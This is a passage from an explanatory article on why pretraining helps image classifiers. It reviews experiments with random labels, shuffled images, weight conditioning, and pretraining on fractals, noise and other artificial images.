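Perfectly general filters can thus produce quite specific features. The claim that deep filters are general holds up well for depthwise filters, but it does not contradict the 2014 finding that upper-layer features are specific to their source. The ResNet-50 transplant bears more directly on that finding because it also kept the channel mixing.

### How much channel mixing is shared

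The VGG networks that Guth and Ménard compared in 2024 give a more direct measure of how widely channel mixing is shared. All of them had the same ten fixed spatial filters, consisting of five common patterns and their negatives. To line up the channels of two networks, Guth and Ménard used the rotation A that minimizes the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

Here φ(x) and φ′(x) are the outputs of the same layer in two networks for an image x. After applying this rotation, the researchers compared the directions in which the next layer's mixing weights vary most.

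Networks trained on different classes had similar weights even when the two sets of 100 ImageNet classes had no class in common. The similarity declined towards the top of the network, a pattern similar to the 2014 result, but here it was measured in the weights themselves, without freezing any layers. Training on more classes, or more varied ones, also increased the number of directions that mattered.

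However, agreement between networks does not by itself indicate shared content. Guth and Ménard also trained networks on different sets of random labels, unrelated to what the images showed, and the networks' mixing weights were still alike up to the fifth layer.

Still, training on true labels produces mostly different mixing weights. So if a network trained on animals learns anything from real classes that also helps with landscapes, it is most likely in the mixing weights of the lower and middle layers. Guth and Ménard did not test this with a transplant.

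## Tests that remove meaning from the labels or the images

If a network learns landscapes faster because it has learned what photographs depict, the speed-up should disappear when the source labels or the target images are meaningless. Two studies from 2020 tested this. Maennel and colleagues gave the source photographs random labels, and Neyshabur and colleagues scrambled the target photographs.

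### Pretraining on random labels

Maennel and colleagues randomly assigned one of five labels to each of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and pretrained a VGG network to memorize the labels. They then replaced its final layer and trained it on 25,000 fresh images, with either the true labels or new random ones. In both cases it learned faster than a randomly initialized network.

Larger weights do not explain this. Training tends to enlarge the weights, because once a network classifies its images correctly, more extreme scores lower the loss further. Maennel and colleagues removed this effect by shrinking each layer's weights to their original overall size before the second round of training. Shrinking them does not change the predictions, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number.

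They also did not train on several crops or mirror images of each photograph, as is common. If two crops of a photograph have the same label, even a random one, the network learns that they belong together, which is a hint about what the photograph shows.

Photographs with random labels still show animals, so a network could memorize a photograph by an ear or a patch of fur. The speed-up might therefore come from features of objects. To rule this out, Maennel and colleagues had to find out what in the pretrained weights caused the speed-up.

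### Why the filters match the image patches

Maennel and colleagues looked at the covariance of the first-layer filters, which describes how much the weights vary and which of them vary together. After training on random labels, the filters had nearly the same principal components as the image patches, which they call alignment. Alignment is a property of many filters taken together. In one experiment, it was visible across 4,480 filters from 70 networks but not obvious from individual filters.

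They also used a symmetry to prove that alignment must occur under idealized conditions. Each patch can be described by its amounts of two principal components, (x₁, x₂), and each filter in the same way by (w₁, w₂), so the filter's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The amounts in the patches are assumed to follow bell curves centred on zero.

1. Reversing the sign of x₁ in every patch gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original.
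2. Reversing the sign of w₁ in every initial filter gives an equally probable starting point, because the random weights favour no direction.
3. Reversing both leaves every output unchanged. The filter (2, 3) gives 13 on the patch (5, 1), and (−2, 3) gives 13 on (−5, 1).
4. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before, and training produces the same filters, except with w₁ reversed.

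The trained filters (w₁, w₂) and (−w₁, w₂) are thus equally probable, so the average of w₁w₂ equals its own negative and must be zero. The two weights are therefore uncorrelated, so the filter covariance has the same principal components as the patch covariance.

The argument assumes random labels because true labels might depend on the sign of x₁, for example if one class tends to be darker than another. In practice, a 3×3 patch contains almost no information about the class, and Maennel and colleagues also measured alignment with true labels. The proof also assumes a training method that treats all directions alike. Maennel and colleagues list Adam among the methods it covers, but Adam sets a separate step size for each weight, which breaks the symmetry. This does not affect their results because their experiments used ordinary gradient steps with momentum.

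The proof does not determine how strongly the filters vary along each component. In the experiments, this variation rose and then fell as the variation in the patches increased. The energy profiles that Chowers and Weiss found to be nearly the same for true and random labels have a similar shape.

### Drawing new filters from the learned covariance

If only the covariance matters, random filters with the same covariance should work as well as the learned ones. Maennel and colleagues tested this in a small network with one convolutional layer of 64 3×3 filters and one hidden fully connected layer. They pretrained it on random labels and calculated the covariance of its filters. Then they drew new filters from a Gaussian distribution with that covariance and gave the rest of the network ordinary random weights.

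On 10,000 new images, these networks learned as fast as networks with the actual pretrained filters, within measurement error, both with true labels and with new random ones. They kept the pattern of variation across the pretrained filters, but none of the particular edges or colour blobs that the first network had learned. For this small network, then, the speed-up did not depend on features of objects.

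Larger filters might behave differently, because a 3×3 filter has little room for structure beyond what covariances capture. Trockman and colleagues tested filters of up to 15×15 pixels in ConvMixers, drawing them at random using the covariances of filters from networks trained on true labels. The drawn filters usually did better than ordinary random ones but not as well as exact copies of the trained filters. Oddly, covariances from a network with only 32 channels per layer worked better than those from a network as wide as the new one.

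Copying more layers from a network trained on random labels increased the speed-up. Maennel and colleagues tried to reproduce this without any pretraining, in a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each. They used the 16 strongest principal components of the image patches as first-layer filters, with made-up weightings that resembled the measured curve. They then passed the images through this layer, used the 16 strongest principal components of its outputs as second-layer filters, and repeated the process for the third layer. For comparison, they built layers from the 16 weakest components. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 training steps with true labels.

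| Convolutional layers set in advance | Strongest components | Weakest components | Copied from random-label pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| First | 33% | 15% | 34% |
| First two | 37% | 14% | 37% |
| All three | 40% | 15% | 39% |

The calculation uses only correlations within patches, but it gave as good a start as pretraining. Most of the benefit was temporary, and after 1,000 steps the network with three calculated layers had a test accuracy of 56%, compared with 53% for the randomly initialized one. By then, the network with copied layers had reached a higher accuracy on its training images than the one with calculated layers (78% compared with 68%), although the two did about equally well on new images.

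Training on random labels can produce features that separate the true classes better. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, trained a transformer on images with random labels, then trained a linear classifier on its outputs with true labels. Accuracy was 11.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 than without the random-label stage. Because random labels carry no information about the true classes, a higher score from a linear classifier doesn't by itself show that pretraining taught a network those classes.

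### When random labels slow training down

Random-label pretraining was harmful in other set-ups. With 50 random classes instead of five, slightly larger initial weights and fewer passes through the images, a pretrained network of the same VGG design learned the fresh images more slowly than a randomly initialized one. Its final accuracy on new images with true labels was below that of the randomly initialized network in both set-ups, even though it had learned faster in the one with five classes.

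The slowdown probably comes from units in the upper layers that stop responding. As a network memorizes random labels, these units respond to fewer and fewer images, and when the labels change, many stop altogether. A unit whose weighted sum is −3 for some image outputs 0, and it would still output 0 if the sum rose to −2.9. If this is true for every image, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect the loss, so backpropagation doesn't update them and the unit stays off. Maennel and colleagues found that activity dropped abruptly just after the switch to new labels and stayed low. The lower layers still provided a head start, but the network had fewer working units to learn with. Widening the fully connected layer from 64 units to 1,024 reduced the harm.

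Later research has found the same effect and further causes. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, observed a sudden rise in dead units when a small network that had memorized random labels for handwritten digits was switched to new ones. Other units began to give positive sums for every image, so they no longer set anything to zero and added little to what the network could compute. In a convolutional network, replacing all the labels at once did the most damage, and replacing 1% at a time did hardly any. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes a way to revive dead units by keeping layers from stretching signals much more in some directions than in others.

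Maennel and colleagues trained about 3,000 networks with varied settings and conclude that random-label pretraining very often speeds up later training and rarely slows it. Their evidence is stronger for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet. In one set of ImageNet experiments, with at most 50,000 source photographs, only ResNet-18 benefited. It was also the only design whose weights they had not scaled back down, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions, so the scale of the weights may explain the result. The experiments show that a speed-up does not require meaningful labels. However, because the source and target images always came from the same dataset, the experiments do not show how large the speed-up would be if the source images showed animals and the target images showed landscapes.

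### Shuffling the target images

Neyshabur and colleagues left the pretraining unchanged but removed the meaning from the target images. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 50,000 images from each of four targets. Three were the photographs, clipart and quick drawings in DomainNet, which depict the same 345 kinds of object. The fourth was a set of chest X-rays.

They then cut the DomainNet images into square blocks and shuffled them. A block of 224×224 pixels is the whole picture. Smaller blocks keep textures and short edges but break up objects, and single-pixel blocks keep only the set of colours. In the most extreme version, they shuffled the red, green and blue values separately, so even the colours changed.

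To compare accuracies, they used the relative gain

100 × (A_P − A_R) / A_P

where A_P is the accuracy of the fine-tuned network and A_R that of the randomly initialized one. On whole clipart images, the accuracies were 74.3% and 57.9%, so the relative gain was 22%. Shuffling makes the task harder for both networks, which would shrink the gap between them even if pretraining remained just as useful. If their accuracies fell to 10% and 7.8%, for example, the gap would be only 2.2 points, but the relative gain would still be 22%. The drawback is that when both accuracies are this low, a small chance difference can change the ratio a good deal.

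On photographs and clipart, the relative gain from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller. Pretraining evidently improved accuracy partly through features that need intact regions of an image. These could equally be objects, contours or textures, because small blocks destroy all three.

The relative gain did not decline in this way on the quick drawings. These are black lines on a white background, so shuffling their pixels leaves little except the amount of ink. The remaining benefit of pretraining therefore did not come from recognizing shapes.

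Neyshabur and colleagues measured training speed as the average training accuracy over the first 100 passes. The pretrained network's average stayed fairly stable at all block sizes, while the randomly initialized network's average fell sharply as the blocks got smaller, so the pretrained network's speed advantage grew as the images lost their meaning.

Training accuracy on shuffled pixels mostly reflects how quickly a network can memorize, since there is little left to recognize. In that respect, the result resembles that of Maennel and colleagues, whose pretrained networks also memorized new random labels faster.

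Some of the advantage may come from the set-up. The researchers used a version of ResNet-50 without batch normalization, a common step that keeps each layer's outputs at a standard scale. Without it, the initial weights matter more. They also fine-tuned the pretrained weights at their original scale, so scale could account for part of the speed-up, as it did when Raghu and colleagues transferred only the scale of the weights to medical images. The comparison also depends on the step size, because on whole images pretrained networks generally did better with small steps and randomly initialized ones with large steps.

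Pretraining still speeds up learning when shuffling leaves nothing to recognize in the images, so faster learning alone is not evidence that a network has learned what pictures depict. The pretrained network may still contain features for fur, wheels or shorelines that would help with whole photographs but that it cannot use on shuffled images.

### What fine-tuned networks have in common

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the features of pairs of networks using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether the same pairs of images have similar features in both networks. It is 1 if the features match apart from rotation and scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the results for chest X-rays.

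| Part of ResNet-50 | Two fine-tuned networks | Fine-tuned network and its ImageNet source | Fine-tuned and randomly initialized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| First group of blocks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Second group | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Third group | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Fourth group | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning kept much of the lower layers and replaced most of the upper ones, as one would expect if edge filters are useful for X-rays but features for dogs are not. On clipart, which shows ordinary objects, the similarity to the ImageNet source in the fourth group was much higher, at 0.50. The measurement is too erratic to show whether the network reused object features, because two networks fine-tuned on clipart had a similarity of only 0.12 to each other in that group.

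The zeros in the last column are also puzzling. Two networks that started from random weights scored almost as low, with 0.002 in the first layer. Yet Chowers and Weiss found nearly identical first-layer profiles in such networks, and Bansal and colleagues could join the lower half of one to the upper half of another with little loss of performance. The difference between pretrained and randomly initialized networks is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

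The networks' mistakes are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. On clipart, exactly one of two fine-tuned networks was wrong on 1,203 images, compared with 1,631 for two randomly initialized networks. But the fine-tuned networks made far fewer mistakes overall. Each made about 16% of its mistakes on images that the other got right, compared with about 13% for the randomly initialized networks.

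The weights changed little during fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues treated all the weights of a network as the coordinates of a point and measured the distance between networks. Two networks fine-tuned on clipart were 178 apart, compared with 822 for two randomly initialized ones. Much of this difference is unavoidable, since the fine-tuned networks started from the same point. However, each had moved about 157 from that point, and they would have ended about 222 apart if they had moved in unrelated directions, so they must have made some of the same changes. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) likewise reports that weights stayed closest to their pretrained values where transfer helped most.

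Another test was to mix the weights of two trained networks, Θ and Θ′:

(1 − λ)Θ + λΘ′

With λ = ½, a weight that is 0.2 in one network and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4 in the mixture. Mixing usually ruins a network, because units in the same position in two networks tend to have different functions. Accuracy fell for mixtures of two networks trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same weights. Mixtures of two fine-tuned networks worked as well as the originals, and sometimes slightly better. Neyshabur and colleagues describe such networks as lying in the same basin, a region of weights in which the loss stays low along the straight line between almost any two points. Networks fine-tuned on clipart were also in the same basin as networks fine-tuned on photographs.

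Pretraining therefore largely determines which basin of the loss landscape fine-tuning reaches. This is true whatever the pretrained weights represent, so a shared basin is not evidence that networks reuse object features rather than edges.

To find out which layers are most sensitive, the researchers moved the weights of a single layer part of the way back to their values before training on the target, added random noise, and checked the loss. They defined the layer's criticality as the smallest value of

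α² ‖θ_F − θ₀‖² / σ²

for which the loss stays below a set limit. Here θ₀ and θ_F are the layer's initial and final weights, α is the fraction of the way from θ₀ to θ_F, and σ is the strength of the noise. A layer that still works close to its initial weights and with a lot of noise has a low criticality.

Criticality mostly increased towards the top of the network, although the first layer was also critical. Neyshabur and colleagues take the increase as support for the view that lower layers are general and upper layers specialized. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) also found that the first layer transferred poorly on every dataset it tested, including natural photographs similar to the source. Lower layers may therefore be general but still need to be adjusted for a new dataset.

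### Low-level statistics or better-conditioned weights

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the speed-up on shuffled pixels to "low-level statistics", meaning the distribution of pixel values. That name is probably misleading, because a distribution of brightness and colour contains little that would take a network long to learn. Covariance alignment does not explain the speed-up either. After shuffling, neighbouring pixels are no more alike than pixels in opposite corners, so filters that match the correlations in photographs have hardly anything to match.

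A more likely explanation is that the pretrained weights are better conditioned, meaning that training can correct different kinds of error at similar rates. Researchers study this with the neural tangent kernel, which for a network with a single output f is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output for image x changes with each weight. If K is large for two images, a training step that corrects one also changes the output for the other. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the images. As long as K stays roughly constant, t steps of size η multiply the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. Errors with small eigenvalues therefore fade slowly, much as the simple network of Chowers and Weiss was slow to learn weak components. Making the eigenvalues more equal helps these errors fade faster.

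Pretraining can improve conditioning even when it uses no photographs. In *Target noise*, Wang and Alkhalifah (2026) trained networks for a few hundred steps to reproduce pure noise, which has no edges, objects or correlations between neighbouring pixels. They then trained the networks to reproduce or restore a real picture. In the network whose kernel they examined, the eigenvalues were more equal after the noise training, and the network learned fine detail sooner than one with ordinary random weights. However, each network learned only a single picture, and none were trained to classify images.

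Luo and Shen's results suggest that something similar can happen in classifiers. They trained GPT-2, a language model pretrained only on text, on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It reached 93.9% accuracy on its training images, compared with 34.2% for the same model trained from random initialization. The text-trained weights can hardly have contained anything about pixels, but they made memorizing images much easier.

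Two networks with the same features and predictions can also learn at different speeds. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the effect of the next training step. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) describes a method that uses such rescaling to improve conditioning.

On intact images, however, the weights have to fit the image statistics as well as be well conditioned. Maennel and colleagues built layers from principal components and, in one version, gave all 16 filters the same weight. The filters were then equally long and at right angles to one another, so they were equally well conditioned whether they came from the strongest or the weakest components. After 100 steps, test accuracy was 43% with three layers of the strongest components and 15% with three layers of the weakest.

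Both explanations can be right, for different images. A pretrained network benefits from filters that match the correlations between pixels when it trains on whole photographs, but probably only from the scale and conditioning of its weights when the pixels are shuffled. To test this, one could train a new network on shuffled pixels, starting from random weights that stretch signals by the same amounts as the pretrained ones. If it learned as fast as the pretrained network, the speed-up on shuffled pixels would not depend on any learned feature.

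### Speed and accuracy at different stages of pretraining

Conditioning explains the gain in accuracy less well than it explains the speed-up. Neyshabur and colleagues saved copies of their network during ImageNet pretraining and fine-tuned each one. The speed-up levelled off after about ten passes through ImageNet. Accuracy on photographs and clipart kept improving until about the sixtieth pass, but accuracy on quick drawings stopped improving after about ten. Later pretraining therefore added something that helped mainly with targets that look like ImageNet, perhaps features for objects, or finer textures and shapes.

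*More Than a Toy* (2022) separates the two benefits mathematically, by analysing simple classifiers built on the kernels of ResNets before and after pretraining. With N training examples, their error falls roughly as

N^−(γ + δ)

where γ is larger when the eigenvalues fall off more steeply, and δ is larger when the true labels depend more on the leading eigenvectors. For CIFAR-10, pretraining lowered γ from 0.54 to 0.27, so the eigenvalues became more equal. On its own, this would have made the classifier learn less from each additional example. But δ rose from −0.47 to −0.09, and the sum increased from 0.07 to 0.18. Doubling the number of examples then cuts the error by about 12%, compared with less than 5% before pretraining.

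More equal eigenvalues can thus explain why a pretrained network needs fewer steps, but not why it needs fewer examples. It needs fewer examples only if its features already match the differences between the true classes, though these may be in texture or outline as well as in the objects themselves.

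## Pretraining without natural photographs

The networks in the random-label and shuffled-image experiments were still pretrained on photographs. A stricter test is to pretrain on images that don't show real scenes, such as mathematical patterns or noise. If such a network learns landscapes faster or better than a randomly initialized one, the benefit can't come from having learned what animals, plants or rocks look like.

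### Drawing a labelled fractal

A fractal is a shape made of smaller copies of itself, like a fern whose fronds look like little ferns. In *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021), Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues generated a million labelled fractals from random numbers and used them to pretrain ResNet-50.

Each fractal comes from a few rules for moving a point. A rule turns the point (x, y) into

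(ax + by + e, cx + dy + f)

The numbers a to d shrink, stretch or turn the picture, and e and f shift it. The recipe has six steps:

1. Choose at random how many rules the fractal will have, from two to eight.
2. Draw the six numbers of each rule at random between −1 and 1.
3. Give each rule a probability in proportion to ad − bc, the factor by which it changes areas.
4. Start from any point, pick a rule according to these probabilities, apply it and mark the new point on a black background. Repeat this about 200,000 times.
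5. Keep the fractal as a new class if its points cover enough of the image. A threshold of about 10% worked best.
6. Make more images for the class by multiplying one of the numbers by a factor between 0.2 and 1.8, and by rotating the picture.

Suppose three rules each halve both coordinates, and the second then adds 0.5 to x while the third adds 0.5 to y. For all three, ad − bc is 0.25, so each has a probability of one third. From (0, 0), the second rule leads to (0.5, 0), the third then leads to (0.25, 0.5), and the first leads to (0.125, 0.25). After thousands of steps, the points fill out a triangle made up of three half-size copies of itself. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first rule widens one of the three copies, but the image keeps the same label.

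The network therefore has to recognize a shape despite moderate distortion, which is a real classification task. When Kataoka and colleagues assigned the fractal labels entirely at random, the network failed to learn them.

### Fractals compared with ImageNet

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 after fine-tuning on five targets. Pascal VOC contains photographs of everyday objects, and Places contains 365 kinds of scene. The fractal source here is a larger version with 10,000 classes.

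| Pretraining source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pascal VOC | Places | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random initialization) | 87.6% | 62.7% | 58.9% | 49.9% | 76.1% |
| Fractals | 94.1% | 77.3% | 73.6% | 50.8% | 71.5% |
| Places | 94.2% | 76.9% | 78.6% | – | 71.4% |
| ImageNet | 96.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 50.3% | – |

On the three object datasets, pretraining on fractals gave 55% to 71% of the improvement that pretraining on ImageNet gave. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 was also about as fast after fractals as after ImageNet, and much faster than training from random initialization. Most of the speed-up evidently doesn't require photographs, at least on that dataset.

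The gains in the table are probably too large for every pretraining source. Jordan's small network reached 94% on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, so ResNet-50's 87.6% from random weights suggests that the training settings did not suit random weights. The differences between pretrained networks are more reliable. ImageNet pretraining beat fractal pretraining by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.3 on CIFAR-100 and 12.2 on Pascal VOC. Kataoka and colleagues attribute ImageNet's lead on CIFAR-100 and Pascal VOC to the animals and tools those datasets share with ImageNet.

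With ImageNet as the target, pretraining on fractals lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and pretraining on the real photographs of Places lowered it by 4.7, so the settings are again a more likely cause than the fractals. When the target was Places, which has well over a million training photographs, no pretraining source changed accuracy much. A landscape network with that much data would apparently gain little final accuracy from pretraining on either animals or fractals.

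### From noise to textures

Fine-tuning on real photographs can hide what a network learned from its pretraining data, because it updates every layer. In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) therefore froze their networks after pretraining and trained only a linear classifier on top.

They trained a network on their unlabeled artificial images using contrastive learning, in which the network receives two altered crops of the same image. Training makes the crops' features more alike and pushes the features of different images apart.

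The simplest images were noise with a power spectrum like that of photographs but no edges. The researchers then gave the noise more realistic colours and adjusted it so that wavelet filters responded weakly in most places and strongly in a few, as they do to photographs. "Dead leaves" images consisted of circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes, layered until they filled the canvas. The researchers also generated images with StyleGAN, a network that normally learns to produce realistic pictures. Instead of training it, they gave it random weights, arranged to produce streaks and swirls in various directions.

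The table shows the results for a network similar to AlexNet, pretrained on about 105,000 images from each source. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and SUN397 contains 397 kinds of scene.

| Source | ImageNet-100 | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 21% | 11% |
| Noise with a realistic spectrum | 31% | 14% |
| The same, with realistic colours | 37% | 15% |
| The same, with realistic wavelet responses | 40% | 17% |
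| Dead leaves | 39% | 23% |
| Untrained StyleGAN | 43% | 22% |
| Places photographs | 55% | 42% |
| ImageNet photographs | 60% | 35% |

Spectrum, colour and wavelet responses each improved results on ImageNet-100. On scenes, pretraining on dead-leaves images, which are made of overlapping shapes, worked better than pretraining on the most elaborate noise, perhaps because the shapes have long, sharp boundaries and partly hide one another. It gave about half the improvement that ImageNet photographs gave. This comparison is fairly close to the landscape case, and it suggests that plain geometric shapes can provide a good part of what a scene classifier gains from an object dataset.

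In a larger experiment, Baradad and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on 1.3 million images per source and tested it on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Random features scored 4.4%, fractals 23.9% and untrained StyleGAN 38.1%. A mixture of four artificial sources scored 40.1%, compared with 55.6% for Places and 67.5% for ImageNet. The mixture gave a little over half of ImageNet's improvement over random features. Fractals did much worse here than their fine-tuning results suggest, so they seem more useful as a starting point for fine-tuning than as a source of features to use unchanged.

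### What makes an artificial image useful

Baradad and colleagues found that variety in the training images mattered more than realism. For each image source, they measured coverage (how much of the range of real photographs it spanned) and realism (the share of its images that looked like real photographs). Accuracy rose with coverage (correlation 0.83) and fell with realism (−0.67). Computer-generated scenes help explain the negative correlation, because they look fairly realistic but resemble one another. Among sources with equal coverage, more realistic ones gave slightly higher accuracy.

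Colours closer to those of ImageNet also correlated with higher accuracy, while the exact slope of the power spectrum made little difference within the natural range. However, the measurements of coverage and realism used the features of an ImageNet classifier, so they are biased towards whatever such a classifier responds to. The sources also differed in many ways at once.

The fractal experiments changed one property at a time. Raising the number of classes from 16 to 1,000 increased accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 16 points, while raising the number of images per class by the same factor increased it by 8.9 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.4%, no better than with random initialization, to 92.9% when each point of a fractal was drawn as a 3×3 pattern instead of a single pixel. Because the overall shapes were the same in both cases, much of the benefit depended on local texture.

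### One photograph, one fractal

A single photograph can provide enough variety to train a network's early layers. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) pretrained convolutional networks on altered copies of one photograph. They cropped, scaled and rotated it, changed its contrast and added noise. The networks learned from tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting which way up a picture is. Their first few layers became as useful as those of a network trained on ImageNet with labels. Their deeper layers were less useful, even after pretraining on a million unlabelled photographs.

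This fits the earlier evidence that edge filters can be learned from patches of a few photographs. A single photograph contains plenty of patches but only a few objects.

Nakamura, Tadokoro and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Backwards*, reduced the fractal source in a similar way, though with vision transformers. Pretraining on 1,000 fractals, one for each class, gave 84.0% on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning, compared with 81.6% for a million fractals. They then made 1,000 slightly different versions of a single fractal by adding small random amounts to the numbers in its rules, and treated each version as a class. People can hardly tell most of these classes apart.

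| Source for the transformer | CIFAR-100 | Pascal VOC | 30 kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random initialization) | 62.1% | 56.2% | 76.2% |
| One fractal | 84.2% | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet with labels | 85.5% | 88.7% | 80.0% |

On scenes, pretraining on a single fractal worked as well as pretraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. On Pascal VOC, ImageNet pretraining was still 8 points better, a lead similar to the one it had with ResNet-50. With MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, pretraining on crops of a single photograph gave 84.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.8% for all of ImageNet.

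Transformers perform poorly when trained from random weights on little data, so pretraining can improve them a lot. These gains therefore don't reliably indicate how much a convolutional network would benefit from pretraining on one fractal.

Accuracy depended critically on the size of the distortion. When the added amounts covered a range of 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 84.2%, but with a range of 0.01 it was 19.9%, far below random initialization. Pretraining on pure noise also failed, giving 1.1% for Gaussian noise and 2.0% for uniform noise. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs a structured shape. However, guessing would give 1%, so the pretrained weights must have been in a state from which fine-tuning could not recover. That could have happened because the pretraining classes were too hard to tell apart, whatever the images contained. The results were also erratic,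 since uniform noise led to 71.1% on ImageNet-100, not far below the 74.8% for random initialization. Baradad and colleagues did get useful features from noise, using a task that their networks could learn.

### Which layers benefit

Kataoka and colleagues froze progressively more of the ResNet-50 they had pretrained on fractals and trained the rest on photographs. The network has five groups of layers, and the first group is a single layer.

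| Frozen groups | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 | 30 kinds of scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 82.7% | 75.9% |
| First | 92.3% | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| First two | 92.0% | 77.5% | 72.9% |
| First three | 89.3% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| First four | 82.7% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| All five | 49.4% | 21.2% | 31.4% |
| Random initialization, none frozen | 87.6% | 75.3% | 70.3% |

With the first two groups frozen, the network still did better on all three targets than one trained from random initialization. When the third group was also frozen, it did worse than the randomly initialized network on ImageNet-100 and on scenes. There was no self-transfer control, so co-adaptation may explain part of the loss in the middle rows. It explains hardly any of the loss with all five groups frozen, which indicates that the upper layers of a network trained on fractals are a poor fit for photographs.

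Results for the lower layers of transformers are similar. When Nakamura and colleagues trained classifiers on the outputs of up to three early layers, the network pretrained on one fractal did better than the one pretrained on ImageNet.

The first-layer filters looked different after fractal pretraining than after ImageNet pretraining, so a copied first layer may be useful even without the usual edge filters and colour blobs.

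### What real photographs still add

Part of ImageNet's lead comes from colour and texture. Salehi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training*, tested this by giving artificial patterns the surface appearance of photographs.

Salehi and colleagues generated patterns by extending the Mandelbrot set, a well-known fractal. For each point c of the picture, one starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. The point belongs to the set if z stays bounded, as it does for c = −1, where the values alternate between −1 and 0. For c = 1, the values grow without limit (1, 2, 5, 26, ...), so the point is outside the set. Salehi and colleagues replaced the squaring step with a tiny neural network that had random weights. Each new set of weights produced a different pattern, and the colour of each point depended on how many steps z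 took to grow past a fixed limit.

They then applied style transfer, which changes a picture's local colours and textures to match those of another picture while keeping its layout. The textures came from about 7,000 real photographs. Style transfer usually relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so to keep ImageNet out of the process, the researchers used a network trained on those 7,000 photographs instead.

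For the test, they pretrained a transformer without labels, froze it and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet-100.

| Source | ImageNet-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| The 7,000 photographs alone | 44.8% | 47.8% |
| 100,000 patterns | 48.5% | 60.6% |
| 100,000 patterns with photographic textures | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-100 photographs | 78.2% | 75.6% |

Realistic surfaces closed about a third of the gap to real photographs on ImageNet-100 and most of it on flowers. The restyled patterns contained no objects, though they may have included recognizable materials such as fur or foliage. Salehi and colleagues say they don't know how much the choice of photographs matters.

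Some of the remaining gap seems to involve objects. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) pretrained transformers on abstract images from short graphics programs. Without training the transformers on any real images, they classified each test photograph by taking the majority class among the labelled photographs with the most similar features.

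| Source | ImageNet | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Best abstract images | 37.9% | 27.1% | 75.2% |
| Places | 47.3% | 19.1% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet | 68.9% | 55.2% | 83.4% |

Pretraining on abstract images worked better than on photographs of places for distinguishing kinds of birds and kinds of flowers, but worse for ImageNet as a whole. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues coloured each region of a photograph according to its features. The centre and spokes of a bicycle wheel had similar features in networks trained on real photographs but not in those trained on abstract images, presumably because the parts look different and had never appeared together in training. As a result, a network trained on abstract images matched a photograph of a scale with a dial to pictures of different objects with similar-looking regions.

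This is the clearest sign so far that a network learns something about the content of pictures from real photographs, namely which parts belong to the same object. The evidence is mainly selected pictures, but one measurement supports it. The measurement scores how closely the main variation in the features follows hand-drawn object outlines, with 100 meaning a perfect match. The network pretrained on the best abstract source scored 56, compared with 62 for Places and 37 for random weights, so it had learned to separate many objects from their surroundings even without real photographs.

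### The resemblance between fractals and nature

One objection to all these experiments is that their images still have much in common with natural photographs. Kataoka and colleagues chose fractals because trees, clouds and coastlines have a similar structure. Baradad and colleagues designed their noise to reproduce known statistics of photographs, and dead-leaves images have both sharp outlines and a power spectrum like that of photographs. A benefit from pretraining on such images could come from their low-level statistics, their shapes or both.

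Some evidence suggests that the resemblance matters. The fractal-pretrained ResNet-50 did better than the ImageNet-pretrained one on a few classes, including pine trees, maple trees, cliffs, mountains and tundra. But these examples come from a list of only the classes where fractal pretraining did better, and a few such results would be likely by chance.

The objection is right that fractals do not separate statistics from shape. Noise with a realistic spectrum comes closest to separating them, because it has no outlines. Pretraining on it added 10 points on ImageNet-100, compared with 39 for ImageNet photographs, so statistics without edges can explain perhaps a quarter of the benefit in that experiment. The objection does not affect the conclusion about objects, since a network can't learn what a dog or a beach looks like from overlapping triangles.

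### Warming up on brackets

In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained vision transformers on sequences of brackets, which have no visual structure, before training them on photographs.

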